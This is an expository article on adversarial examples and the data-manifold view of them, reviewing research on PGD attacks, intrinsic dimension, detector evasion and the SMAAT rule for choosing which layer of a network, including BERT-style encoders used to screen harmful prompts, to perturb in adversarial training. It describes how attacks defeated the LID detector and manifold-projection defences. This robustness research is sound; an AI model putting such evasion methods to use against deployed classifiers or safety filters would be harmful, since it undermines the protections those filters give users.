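# Off-manifold adversarial examples and intrinsic dimension: which layer of a network to perturb in adversarial training

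## What do adversarial examples, data manifolds and intrinsic dimension mean?

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberate changes in its input. The developer searches for changes that make the network err, and adjusts the network until it answers correctly despite them. Usually the search alters the input itself, such as the pixels of an image. It can also alter the numbers that one of the network's inner layers computes from the input, in which case the developer has to choose a layer. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) proposed a rule for that choice, based on the geometry of the data inside the network, in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*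 (2025).

### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input, or an internal representation, with a small perturbation deliberately chosen to make the network make a mistake. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes making such inputs as an "evasion attack", in which the attacker changes the input rather than the trained model and keeps the modified input close to the original by some measure of distance. The change may be a pattern in an image too faint for a human to notice, or a single word in a text. Altinisik and colleagues give the example of replacing "movie" with "film" in a review. Such a swap can change a classifier's prediction from positive to negative, even though the praise is the same.

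The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), defines "small" by setting the largest size a perturbation may have in a stated norm, which is a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the ℓ∞ norm, under which ε limits the change in each coordinate separately, so every pixel may shift by up to ε at the same time. Under the ordinary Euclidean norm, ε limits the length of the whole displacement, so a large change in one pixel leaves less room for change in the others. Because the same ε allows different changes under different norms, a robustness figure means little unless both the norm and the budget are given.

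A word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, so attacks on text are limited in other ways. In the tests by Altinisik and colleagues, an attack could replace at most 10% of the words in a film review, and the altered text had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a separate language model.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

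$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, and f the network with weights θ. The loss ℓ grows as the network's output moves further from the label. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss at the current weights. Training is the outer minimum, over the weights, of this worst-case loss averaged over the data distribution 𝒟. This form is useful because a small enough worst-case loss on an input guarantees that no perturbation within the budget makes the network misclassify it.

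For a deep network nobody can in general compute the inner maximum exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks as δ varies. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that takes repeated small steps. (The name speaks of descent because the method descends on the negative of the loss. On the loss itself it climbs.) One step reads

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^{t}),y\big)\right)$$

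The search starts from a random point within the budget around x. At each step, a forward pass runs the network on the current point to compute the loss. A backward pass then works from the loss back to the input to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each coordinate. The step uses only the sign of each rate and moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. If a coordinate is then outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the edge. For example, if a pixel's original value is 0.50, ε = 0.03, α = 0.01, and brightening the pixel always raises the loss, a random start at 0.51 leads to 0.52 and then 0.53. The next step would bring the pixel to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53.

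Mądry and colleagues tested how good this approximation is by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended on peaks that were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients will find much more damaging perturbations than PGD does. They acknowledged that this evidence is empirical, not a proof, and that isolated higher peaks may exist.

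Two measures describe the result of such training: clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs under a stated attack. Against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tested, their networks had a robust accuracy of over 89% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

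Adversarial training with PGD takes more computing time than ordinary training. Each PGD step needs the gradient at the point the previous step reached, so the steps must run one after another, and each takes a complete forward and backward pass. Ordinary training needs one such pair of passes for each update of the weights. A search of P steps adds P more pairs, so an update takes P + 1 times as much computation, the figure given in *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020). *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) rounded it to P times. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reported that seven-step training of one image classifier on CIFAR-10 took about four days on a single graphics processor of the time.

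Shafahi and colleagues avoided most of this computation by taking the gradient for the attack from the same backward pass that updates the weights, but each pass still runs through the whole network. If the perturbation enters at an inner layer instead, the layers below it give the same output at every step of the search, so only the layers above have to be recomputed. Perturbing a higher layer therefore takes less computation.

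### A representation as a point in space

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's representation of the input. A list of d numbers specifies a point in d-dimensional space, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. The number d is called the layer's ambient dimension, or width. In the base version of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, d is 768 at every layer.

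A language model of this type computes a separate list of numbers for every word or fragment of a word. Altinisik and colleagues follow just one of these lists through the layers. For BERT, it is the list for a special marker at the front of the text, which classifiers use as a summary of the whole text. For models that generate text, it is the list for the last word or fragment.

If we treat a representation as a point, a perturbation is a short vector δ from that point to a nearby one. Latent adversarial training adds δ to a representation in an inner layer instead of to the input, and otherwise solves the same min-max problem.

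### Manifold, intrinsic dimension, codimension

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, even if it curves at a larger scale. A sheet of paper hanging in a room is an example. Locating a point in the room takes three numbers, but locating a point on the sheet takes only two, even if the sheet is bent or rolled up. The sheet therefore has intrinsic dimension m = 2, and the room has ambient dimension d = 3. The codimension d − m is 1, which means that one independent direction leads off the sheet. A thread in the same room has intrinsic dimension 1 and codimension 2.

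The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This set is called the data manifold. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two arguments for the hypothesis in the case of images. First, slightly changing a photograph's brightness or contrast gives a neighbouring point that is also a photograph. Second, pixels drawn at random almost never form a picture, so real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values.

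Pope and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at 26 to 43, depending on a setting of the estimator. Each image consists of 150,528 numbers at the usual resolution (224 × 224 pixels in three colours), so the codimension is more than 150,000. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image, the estimate was 13 to 26. Dividing m by d gives the normalised intrinsic dimension, which can be compared across spaces of different width. It is at most 0.03% for ImageNet and 0.85% for CIFAR-10.

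These are estimates of something that no one can observe directly. To test the method, Pope and colleagues took a network that turns random numbers into pictures of dogs, let only ten of those numbers vary, and got an estimate close to ten. This shows that the method can work on images, but not that natural images lie on a manifold, a hypothesis that Pope and colleagues call controversial.

The same concepts apply inside a network. One layer's representations of all the training data form a cloud of points in that layer's space, and this cloud has its own intrinsic dimension. Both m and d can change from layer to layer.

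### On the sheet or off it

A perturbation is on-manifold if it moves a data point along the manifold, like a speck of dust sliding along the sheet of paper to a place where other dust could lie. It is off-manifold if it moves the point away from the manifold, like the speck rising into the air, where no dust settles. For images, changing the lighting of a scene is roughly an on-manifold move, while adding static is an off-manifold one. Most real perturbations do some of both, and data scatter a little around any manifold, so the distinction needs a tolerance. An adversarial example is off-manifold if its distance from the data manifold exceeds that tolerance.

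To measure the departure, Altinisik and colleagues approximate the unknown manifold with a flat space. They find the directions along which the data in a layer vary most and keep enough of them to reproduce the data up to a tolerance γ (gamma). These directions span the flat space. The part of a representation that they fail to reproduce is its projection error, and a representation counts as off-manifold if this error is larger than γ. If the manifold is a sheet lying on a table, the projection error of a speck is its height above the table.

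Because this simplification uses a flat space to represent the manifold, the measure can miss departures from a strongly curved one. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, extends in three dimensions, so a flat space that contains it must be the whole three-dimensional space. A speck floating in the middle of the roll then has a projection error of zero, even though it is far from the paper.

### The claim under examination

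Altinisik and colleagues began with the difference between encoder and decoder language models. Encoders such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa turn a text into a representation, which another component uses to classify the text or retrieve similar ones. Decoders such as LLaMA generate text one fragment at a time. Encoders often support decoders by screening for harmful prompts or retrieving passages for an answer.

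Adversarial training affects encoders differently from image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, by the figures that Altinisik and colleagues cite, it improves robustness by around 40% and lowers clean accuracy by 8%. For encoders on AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the gain in robustness is only about 10%, but clean accuracy goes up by 1%. Their explanation, and the advice they draw from it, comes down to three premises:

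1. The lower the intrinsic dimension of the data in a layer relative to the layer's width, the more often adversarial examples made in that layer are off-manifold.
2. Training on off-manifold adversarial examples gives robustness, and training on on-manifold ones gives clean accuracy.
3. One should therefore perturb the layer in which the data have the lowest intrinsic dimension.

Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the first layer. According to Altinisik and colleagues, the normalised intrinsic dimension at that layer is low in image models and decoders but high in the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, where it falls with depth. Ordinary adversarial training would then give an encoder mostly on-manifold examples, which would improve its accuracy but reduce its robustness. Their method, SMAAT (Scalable Manifold Aware Adversarial Training), perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension.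 In encoders this is the last layer, where searching for a perturbation also takes the least compute. In image models and decoders it is the first layer, so SMAAT is the same as ordinary adversarial training.

The layer with the "lowest intrinsic dimension" can mean the one with the lowest m or the lowest m/d, where m is the intrinsic dimension and d is the layer's width. In BERT, both measures select the same layer because all the layers have the same width. In a convolutional image network, the width shrinks towards the output, so m can fall from one layer to the next while m/d rises, and the two measures may then select different layers.

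Some of the premises also have more support than others. Altinisik and colleagues measured the link between intrinsic dimension and off-manifold examples in eight models. But they rely largely on earlier work, most of it about inputs, for the separate effects of off-manifold and on-manifold training, and they extend the idea to inner layers by intuition. The advice to perturb the lowest-dimensional layer depends on this extension. It also depends on the assumption that perturbing BERT's last layer prepares the model for an attacker who can only change words.

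## Do adversarial examples leave the data manifold?

The argument for SMAAT assumes that adversarial examples tend to leave the data manifold wherever the data fill few of the available dimensions. This idea came from trying to explain why an image classifier can tell cats from dogs in new photographs almost without error, yet mistake nearly any cat for a dog after a change too faint to see. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, wrote that the classes seem to be well separated and yet to touch everywhere. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that tiny pockets of wrong answers fill the space around the data but are too rare to turn up in a test set. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that many small changes, one per pixel, add up to a large change in the output of a nearly linear network. Tanay and Griffin found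 neither explanation convincing and proposed that the boundary between the classes runs close alongside the data.

### A boundary that tilts towards the data

In a simple two-dimensional example, the data manifold is a horizontal line, with all the cat images on its left half and all the dog images on its right half. A vertical boundary through the midpoint separates them. For a cat image one unit from the midpoint, the shortest path to the boundary is one unit long and runs along the line, towards the dogs.

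If we rotate the boundary about the midpoint until it is almost horizontal, rising one unit in ten, every point on the line stays on the same side, so the classifier is exactly as accurate on the data. But the boundary now passes about 0.1 units from the cat, almost directly below it. A step of that length takes the cat off the line and across the boundary, and brings it hardly any closer to the dogs.

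The drawing is misleading about random steps. On a flat page, a random step from the cat would often cross the boundary too, but in a space of thousands of dimensions it hardly ever points towards the boundary. This is why a network can withstand random noise and still fail under a much smaller perturbation that an attacker has chosen.

Real data scatter a little around any line, so tilting the boundary does change some labels. Tanay and Griffin calculated how many for a linear classifier and normally distributed data:

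$$\text{fraction changed}=\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_{\text{off}}}{v_{\text{on}}}}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_{\text{off}}}{v_{\text{on}}}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

Here v_on is the variance of the data along the line, v_off is the variance across it, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the boundary's angles from the vertical before and after tilting. If v_off is a millionth of v_on, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it leaves points on the line about a sixth as far from the boundary as before.

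Tanay and Griffin traced the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting chance features of its training data. They then compared each trained boundary with the one midway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle between the two was about 5% of a right angle under the strongest penalty and 92% under the weakest. The least regularised classifiers made more errors on new digits and relied on directions in which the digits vary very little. But no boundary tilted along a direction in which the digits do not vary at all, because such a direction cannot help to fit them. The "off-manifold" directions in these experiments were therefore ones in which the data varied slightly.

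The mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that deep networks have a curved equivalent of the tilt of the decision boundary. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt. In its experiments, training against stronger attacks left adversarial examples closer to an estimate of the image manifold, as expected if the conjecture is right.

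### A boundary with dimples

For deep networks, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a different picture in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. They trained a small network on data lying on a horizontal sheet halfway up a box, in red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. The decision boundary was a second, nearly horizontal sheet close to the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the clusters. It had shallow bulges, called dimples, that dipped just below the red clusters and rose just above the blue ones.

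This happens because of how training moves the boundary. Suppose the boundary starts well above the data, with the red points on the wrong side and the blue points on the right side. Updates push it down at the red points and do nothing at the blue ones, and the whole boundary quickly sinks towards the sheet. Shamir and colleagues call this the clinging phase. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, the boundary bends to pass each cluster on the correct side. Shallow bends are easier to learn than deep ones, and they are enough if the network's output changes steeply with height. But that steepness also means a short vertical step reverses the classification.

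If this is right, adversarial perturbations should be short, roughly perpendicular to the manifold, and more like noise than like the other class. Adversarial training should deepen the dimples, so that an attacker has to move farther off the manifold. The best attack on a robust network should then include more movement along the manifold, which would explain why perturbations against robust networks look more like the target class.

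Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in two and three dimensions. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated without falling further. That is consistent with the model, but the average distance alone does not show that the boundary has dimples.

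### Attacks confined to the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues had to estimate the manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They changed each number in the code slightly and rebuilt the image. The resulting changes in the image give a set of directions that span a flat patch, which approximates the manifold near that image. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used only two classes from each.

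They then ran PGD in three ways: without restriction, with every step projected onto the patch, and with every step projected off it. Separately, they took ordinary PGD perturbations and divided the length of each by the length of its on-manifold part. A high ratio means the perturbation points mostly off the manifold.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image (d) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
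| Numbers in the code (m) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance to an adversarial example, on-manifold steps only (unrestricted = 100%) | 364% | 623% | 570% |
| Distance, off-manifold steps only | 103% | 101% | 102% |
| Length ratio, adversarial perturbations | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Length ratio expected for random vectors | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |

The attacker had to move four to six times as far when movement off the manifold was forbidden, but hardly any farther when movement along it was. On CIFAR-10, an on-manifold attack that made the classifier label a plane "bird" recoloured the plane and shortened its wings, while the off-manifold attack added faint noise around it.

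The last row of the table weakens the result. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all d directions, of which only m lie in the manifold, so its expected length ratio is about √(d/m). As Shamir and colleagues note, only a ratio above this level indicates a preference for off-manifold directions. The ratio for CIFAR-10 is slightly above it. On MNIST and ImageNet, adversarial perturbations pointed along the manifold more than random vectors do.

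The distances are not separate evidence either, because both experiments measure the same angle. Shamir and colleagues assume that a network is almost linear over such short steps. If so, an attack confined to the manifold must travel farther by exactly the length ratio, which predicts about 368%, 559% and 550%, close to the measured values. The experiments show that adversarial perturbations are mostly off-manifold, but for two of the three datasets the number of off-manifold directions is enough to explain this. According to the dimpled manifold model, training also makes the output especially steep in those directions, but the table gives little support for that claim. The argument from intrinsic dimension may not need it, since √(d/m) already rises as m/d falls.

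Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was over 90% confident that it belonged to a given class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of a class vary in about ten by the same measure. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those whose class regions had fewer dimensions were more robust. These results agree with the claim by Shamir and colleagues that huge numbers of unnatural images surround the data and that networks classify them with confidence, but they don't require a dimpled boundary.

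### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, looked for signs of departure from the manifold in the distances between a point and its neighbours. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. If data spread evenly around a point, the rate at which neighbours accumulate with distance therefore gives the dimension of the set they lie on. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is this rate at a single point. Ma and colleagues estimated it from the distances r₁ to r_k of the k nearest neighbours:

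$$\text{estimated LID}=\frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1)+\ln(r_k/r_2)+\dots+\ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

The estimate is high when all the neighbours are about equally far away. For a point on a line with neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 1.7, a rough figure because there are only four neighbours. If the point rises three units above the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate increases to 4.2.

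This is one reason to read a high score as a sign that a point has left the manifold, and Ma and colleagues gave two more. A perturbation can alter every coordinate, so it has many more degrees of freedom than the data. An adversarial example is also likely to have neighbours from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than any one of those classes.

They tested the idea on a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, which they divided into 26 stages. At each stage they scored normal images, adversarial images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, using the 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images. The main attack was Carlini and Wagner's, which searches for a very small perturbation that changes the network's answer. The scores did not separate adversarial images from the rest in the early convolutional stages. They began to separate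 them in the fully connected layers near the end, and worked best at the final stage, which outputs the class probabilities. A detector that combined the scores from all stages had an AUC of 98.9% against the main attack and 82.4% against a simple one-step attack. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold in pixel space, yet the noisy images scored about the same as normal ones. A high score therefore can't just mean that the pixels have left the image manifold. Adversarial examples score differently only in late layers, so the result is better evidence about the representations in those layers, where an adversarial example may sit between the clusters of two classes.

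### The defeat of the detector

Ma and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack. When the detector used all stages, the attack failed on every image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained that this failure was weak evidence of the detector's robustness. The penalty depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these change as the attack alters the image, so following the gradient moves the search in the wrong direction.

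Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier as if no detector existed, but kept perturbing each image past the decision boundary until the network was highly confident in the wrong class. With changes of at most 0.015 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack reduced accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Training the detector on such examples does not solve the problem. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained and tested the detector on the same attack at the same confidence setting. On CIFAR-10, it caught 89% of Carlini and Wagner's examples at the lowest setting but only 40% at the highest. When the examples came from an attack on a different network, it caught between 1% and 18%.

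These results refute the claim that high LID marks adversarial examples in general. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID is merely a by-product of certain attacks. The results do not show that the undetected examples were on the data manifold, because LID measures how neighbours are spaced, not how far a point is from the manifold. A high-confidence adversarial example may lie deep inside the wrong class's cluster in the late layers, surrounded by ordinary neighbours, while its pixels form an image that no camera would produce.

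### Projecting inputs back onto the manifold

If adversarial examples are off-manifold, moving an input back to the nearest point on the manifold before classifying it should undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues examined two defences that work this way, using a generative model to approximate the manifold. One of them, PixelDefend, replaces an image with a nearby one that has a higher probability under the model. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by replacing the defence with a simple approximation when they computed gradients.

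Defense-GAN searches a generator's possible outputs for the one closest to the input, and classifies that output instead. On MNIST, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs, at about one and a half times the distortion that an undefended classifier required. Even a perfect projection onto the generator's outputs would leave these examples unchanged. The actual defence projected imperfectly and often disrupted them, so Athalye and colleagues needed a different attack, which succeeded 45% of the time. The examples on the generator's manifold may still be off the true manifold of digits, because a generator can also produce malformed digits that nobody would write.

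### What "off" means when only samples are known

All of this work measures departure from a substitute for the manifold. The substitutes differ, so a perturbation that leaves one may stay on another. Shamir and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images 128 dimensions, about five times the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues, and gave ImageNet images 3,584, more than eighty times Pope and colleagues' estimate. Some recent work uses much cruder substitutes. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026), for example, pulls images towards the manifold by resizing them or reducing the number of colour levels.

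Whether an image counts as on-manifold depends as much on the tolerance, the distance from the estimated manifold that is still accepted, as on the estimate itself. The autoencoders that Shamir and colleagues used reconstructed images with an average Euclidean error of 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, while the unrestricted adversarial perturbations had average lengths of only about 0.3 and 0.15. (The mean squared errors in the same paper imply smaller reconstruction errors, but these are still larger than the perturbations.) Natural images were therefore farther from the estimated manifold than the attack moved them, so a tolerance wide enough to include them would also include most of their adversarial versions. Shamir and colleagues could tell which way a perturbation pointed relative to the manifold, but their estimate was too coarse to tell whether the perturbed image was on it.

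More data would help, but only slowly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that a common estimator based on each point's two nearest neighbours gives too low a dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the true dimension, so they treat its results as lower bounds. In a comparison of a network's layers, such an estimator is likely to fall short most in the layers with the highest dimension, which would make the layers look more alike than they are.

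## Why is it harder to leave the manifold where its dimension is high?

Altinisik and colleagues give only a one-sentence argument for their first premise, that adversarial examples are more often off-manifold where the data fill few of a layer's dimensions. Deriving this premise in simple cases shows which properties of the data and training it depends on.

### Counting directions

Suppose the data lie on a flat manifold of m dimensions in a space of d dimensions. We can turn the axes so that m of them run along the manifold and the other d − m lead off it. A random perturbation has no preferred direction, so each axis gets on average the same share, 1/d, of its squared length. The expected share that leads off the manifold is therefore

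$$\frac{d-m}{d}=1-\frac{m}{d}$$

which is one minus the normalised intrinsic dimension. At BERT's width, d = 768, the share is 97.4% for m = 20 and 47.9% for m = 400. (These values of m are illustrative, not measurements.)

The share falls gradually as m rises, but the number of off-manifold perturbations can fall abruptly, because an example counts as off-manifold only if its distance from the manifold exceeds the tolerance γ. A random perturbation of length 1 ends about 0.99 from the manifold if m = 20 and about 0.69 if m = 400, and nearly all random perturbations come close to these averages in a space with this many dimensions. With γ = 0.8, almost every perturbation is off-manifold for m = 20 and almost none for m = 400. With γ = 0.5, almost all are off-manifold in both cases. The proportion of off-manifold examples depends on the budget and the tolerance as well as on m/d.

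Slight curvature barely changes this calculation. If a manifold curves like a circle of radius R, a straight step of length t tangent to it ends about t²/(2R) away from it. For a step of 1 and a radius of 10, that distance is 0.05.

### Weights that training leaves unchanged

Attackers follow the gradient rather than perturbing at random, and the gradient depends on what the classifier has learned. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input x by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, z = w·x, whose sign determines the class. The score changes fastest in the direction of w, the vector of weights, so an attack moves along w or directly against it. How far the attack moves off the manifold therefore depends on how much of w points off it.

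Training starts from random weights with standard deviation s. Each step of gradient descent then adds multiples of the training inputs to w. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, these steps never change the part of w perpendicular to it, which adds nothing to the score of any data point. After training, that part still consists of d − m random numbers of typical size s, so its length is about s√(d − m).

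For an attacker, these leftover weights are useful. A perturbation of length r along them changes the score by r·s√(d − m), so a purely off-manifold attack reverses the classification once its length exceeds

$$r=\frac{|z|}{s\sqrt{d-m}}$$

With z = 2, s = 0.05 and d = 768, again chosen only for illustration, the attack needs a length of 1.46 if m = 20, 2.09 if m = 400 and 4.85 if m = 700. The length grows because the attack has fewer leftover weights to exploit when the data fill more dimensions. But the effect is modest until the data fill most of the space. Going from 20 dimensions to 400 lengthens the attack by less than half.

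This formula contains d − m, not m/d. However, developers often set s to about 1/√d, which keeps the scores at a similar size whatever the width. The leftover weights then have a length of √(1 − m/d), so the required attack depends only on the normalised intrinsic dimension, m/d. This is a reason to compare layers of different widths by m/d rather than m.

An ordinary PGD attack can also move along the manifold. Before training, w is a random vector, so the off-manifold share of the attack's squared length is again about 1 − m/d. Training then usually lengthens the on-manifold part of w. If that part reaches a length of 2 in the example with m = 20, the off-manifold share falls from 97.4% to 32%. With m = 700 and the same on-manifold length, the share is only 4%. A low intrinsic dimension still makes attacks more off-manifold, but the share can be far below 1 − m/d. This fits Shamir and colleagues'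 finding that adversarial perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet pointed along the manifold more than random vectors do.

### Two-layer networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer. Each of the h hidden units computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (ReLU). The network's score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight of +1/√h or −1/√h. Training changes only the hidden units' weights, which start with a spread of 1/√d. It uses no weight decay (a penalty on large weights). As in the linear case, each update is a multiple of a training input, so the parts of the weights perpendicular to the data keep their initial values.

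Their first theorem concerns the gradient of the score at a point in the data subspace. Let a be the fraction of hidden units that are active, meaning that their weighted sum is not negative. With a probability of at least 1 − e^(−(d−m)/16),

$$\left\|\text{gradient perpendicular to the data}\right\|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{a}{2}\left(1-\frac{m}{d}\right)}$$

A large gradient does not guarantee an adversarial example, because hidden units switch on and off as the input moves. For their second theorem, Melamed and colleagues therefore constructed a perturbation. They added up the leftover weights of all the units that push the score towards the other class, and subtracted those of all the units that push it towards the current one. Random vectors in a wide space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so moving in this direction raises the weighted sum of every unit in the first sum without raising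 that of any unit they subtracted. If b is the fraction of hidden units that are active and push towards the other class, a perturbation of this kind reverses the classification at a length of at most

$$\frac{8\sqrt{2}\,|z|}{b\,\sqrt{1-m/d}}$$

The same perturbation works for every point in the subspace, apart from its sign and length. Both bounds depend on 1 − m/d. As this quantity increases, the guaranteed gradient becomes steeper and the guaranteed attack becomes shorter.

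The second theorem applies only when d − m is at least 32(h − 1)ln(h²d). For d = 768 and m = 20, this permits no more than three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof. The bound is also loose at d = 768. If b = 1/4, it guarantees an attack whose length is about 46 times the magnitude of the score, but an input whose coordinates are around 1 has a length of only 28. The result becomes informative when d is much larger, because the length of such an input grows like √d. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the scores of the points nearest the boundary grow no faster than (log d)², since training effectively stops once the loss is tiny.

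The experiments went beyond the theorems, using three-layer networks trained on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. They used PGD to find the distance from 200 points to the decision boundary. Making the first layer's initial weights smaller increased this distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks perpendicular to the data, but hardly changed it for attacks within the data subspace. This is good evidence that the leftover weights cause the off-manifold weakness.

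Weight decay has a similar effect. Each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, and training on the data does not increase them again. If ηλ is 0.0001, they shrink to 37% of their initial size after 10,000 steps, which lengthens the required attack in the linear example with m = 20 from 1.46 to about 4.0. After 50,000 steps they are below 1% of their initial size. On small datasets that lay on a line or a plane, Melamed and colleagues found that weight decay moved the decision boundary until it was almost perpendicular to the data. This may be why Tanay and Griffin's regularised linear classifiers never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all.

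### Curved and noisy data

The argument from leftover weights assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, so curvature can weaken it much more than it weakens the argument from counting directions. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its points span a plane, so training changes the weights in both directions of that plane. The number of untrained directions is d minus the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds all the data. A strongly curved manifold may therefore leave no untrained directions, even if m is small. Melamed and colleagues list as an open problem the conditions under which a small perpendicular perturbation exists for a curved manifold.

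For images, the linear and intrinsic dimensions differ considerably. Melamed and colleagues found that the first 98 linear directions of CIFAR-10 account for 90% of its variance and the first 216 for 95%. Pope and colleagues estimated its intrinsic dimension at only 13 to 26. The gap matters for SMAAT because it chooses a layer using an estimate of intrinsic dimension that allows for curvature, but defines "off-manifold" using linear directions.

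Noise has a similar effect. The last 5% of the variance in CIFAR-10 is spread over more than 2,800 directions. Training inputs have small components in those directions, so the updates also change the weights along them. With few training examples, these updates can fit chance patterns in the noise and make the boundary more vulnerable. With many examples, the noise tends to average out, but any pattern in it that correlates with the label remains.

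Inputs stay fixed during training, but the representations in an inner layer move as the layers below it change. A weight that no longer affects any data point may have done so earlier in training, and so may have moved from its random initial value.

### When training shapes the off-manifold weights

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) disputed that leftover initial weights are the main cause of off-manifold attacks. It relied on an earlier theorem that if networks of this kind are trained indefinitely, their weights grow without limit and the direction of the weights approaches a weighted combination of the training inputs. If the data lie in a flat subspace, this combination has no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the leftover initial weights shrink toward zero relative to the other weights.

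The linear example shows how this fits with the findings of Melamed and colleagues. Longer training increases the score z but does not change the leftover weights, so if z rises from 2 to 20, the length of the off-manifold attack needed for m = 20 rises from 1.46 to 14.6. The weakness they described thus depends on when training stops and how large the initial weights are. Haldar and colleagues accept that it still matters in practice, because real training is always finite.

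Haldar and colleagues' own explanation does not depend on the initial weights. In their model, the data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. Within a cluster, points vary in m dimensions. A distance-preserving embedding places the points in d dimensions. Each cluster then receives its own random shift, with variance τ² in every coordinate, plus a little noise. Most of each shift is in off-manifold directions. Because all the points in a cluster share one shift and one label, the network can use the shift to recognise the class. Training therefore builds up off-manifold weights, which they call "volatile biases". On ordinary data these weights act as a constant added to each hidden unit's input, but an attacker can change their contribution.

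Haldar and colleagues proved that such a network, trained to convergence, classifies new points from the clusters correctly with high probability. They also proved that it has adversarial examples of two kinds. If c is the smaller class's share of the clusters, perturbations of the following orders of size are enough:

| | Euclidean norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | m / (c τ √(k(d − m))) | m √(log(2(d − m))) / (c τ (d − m)) |
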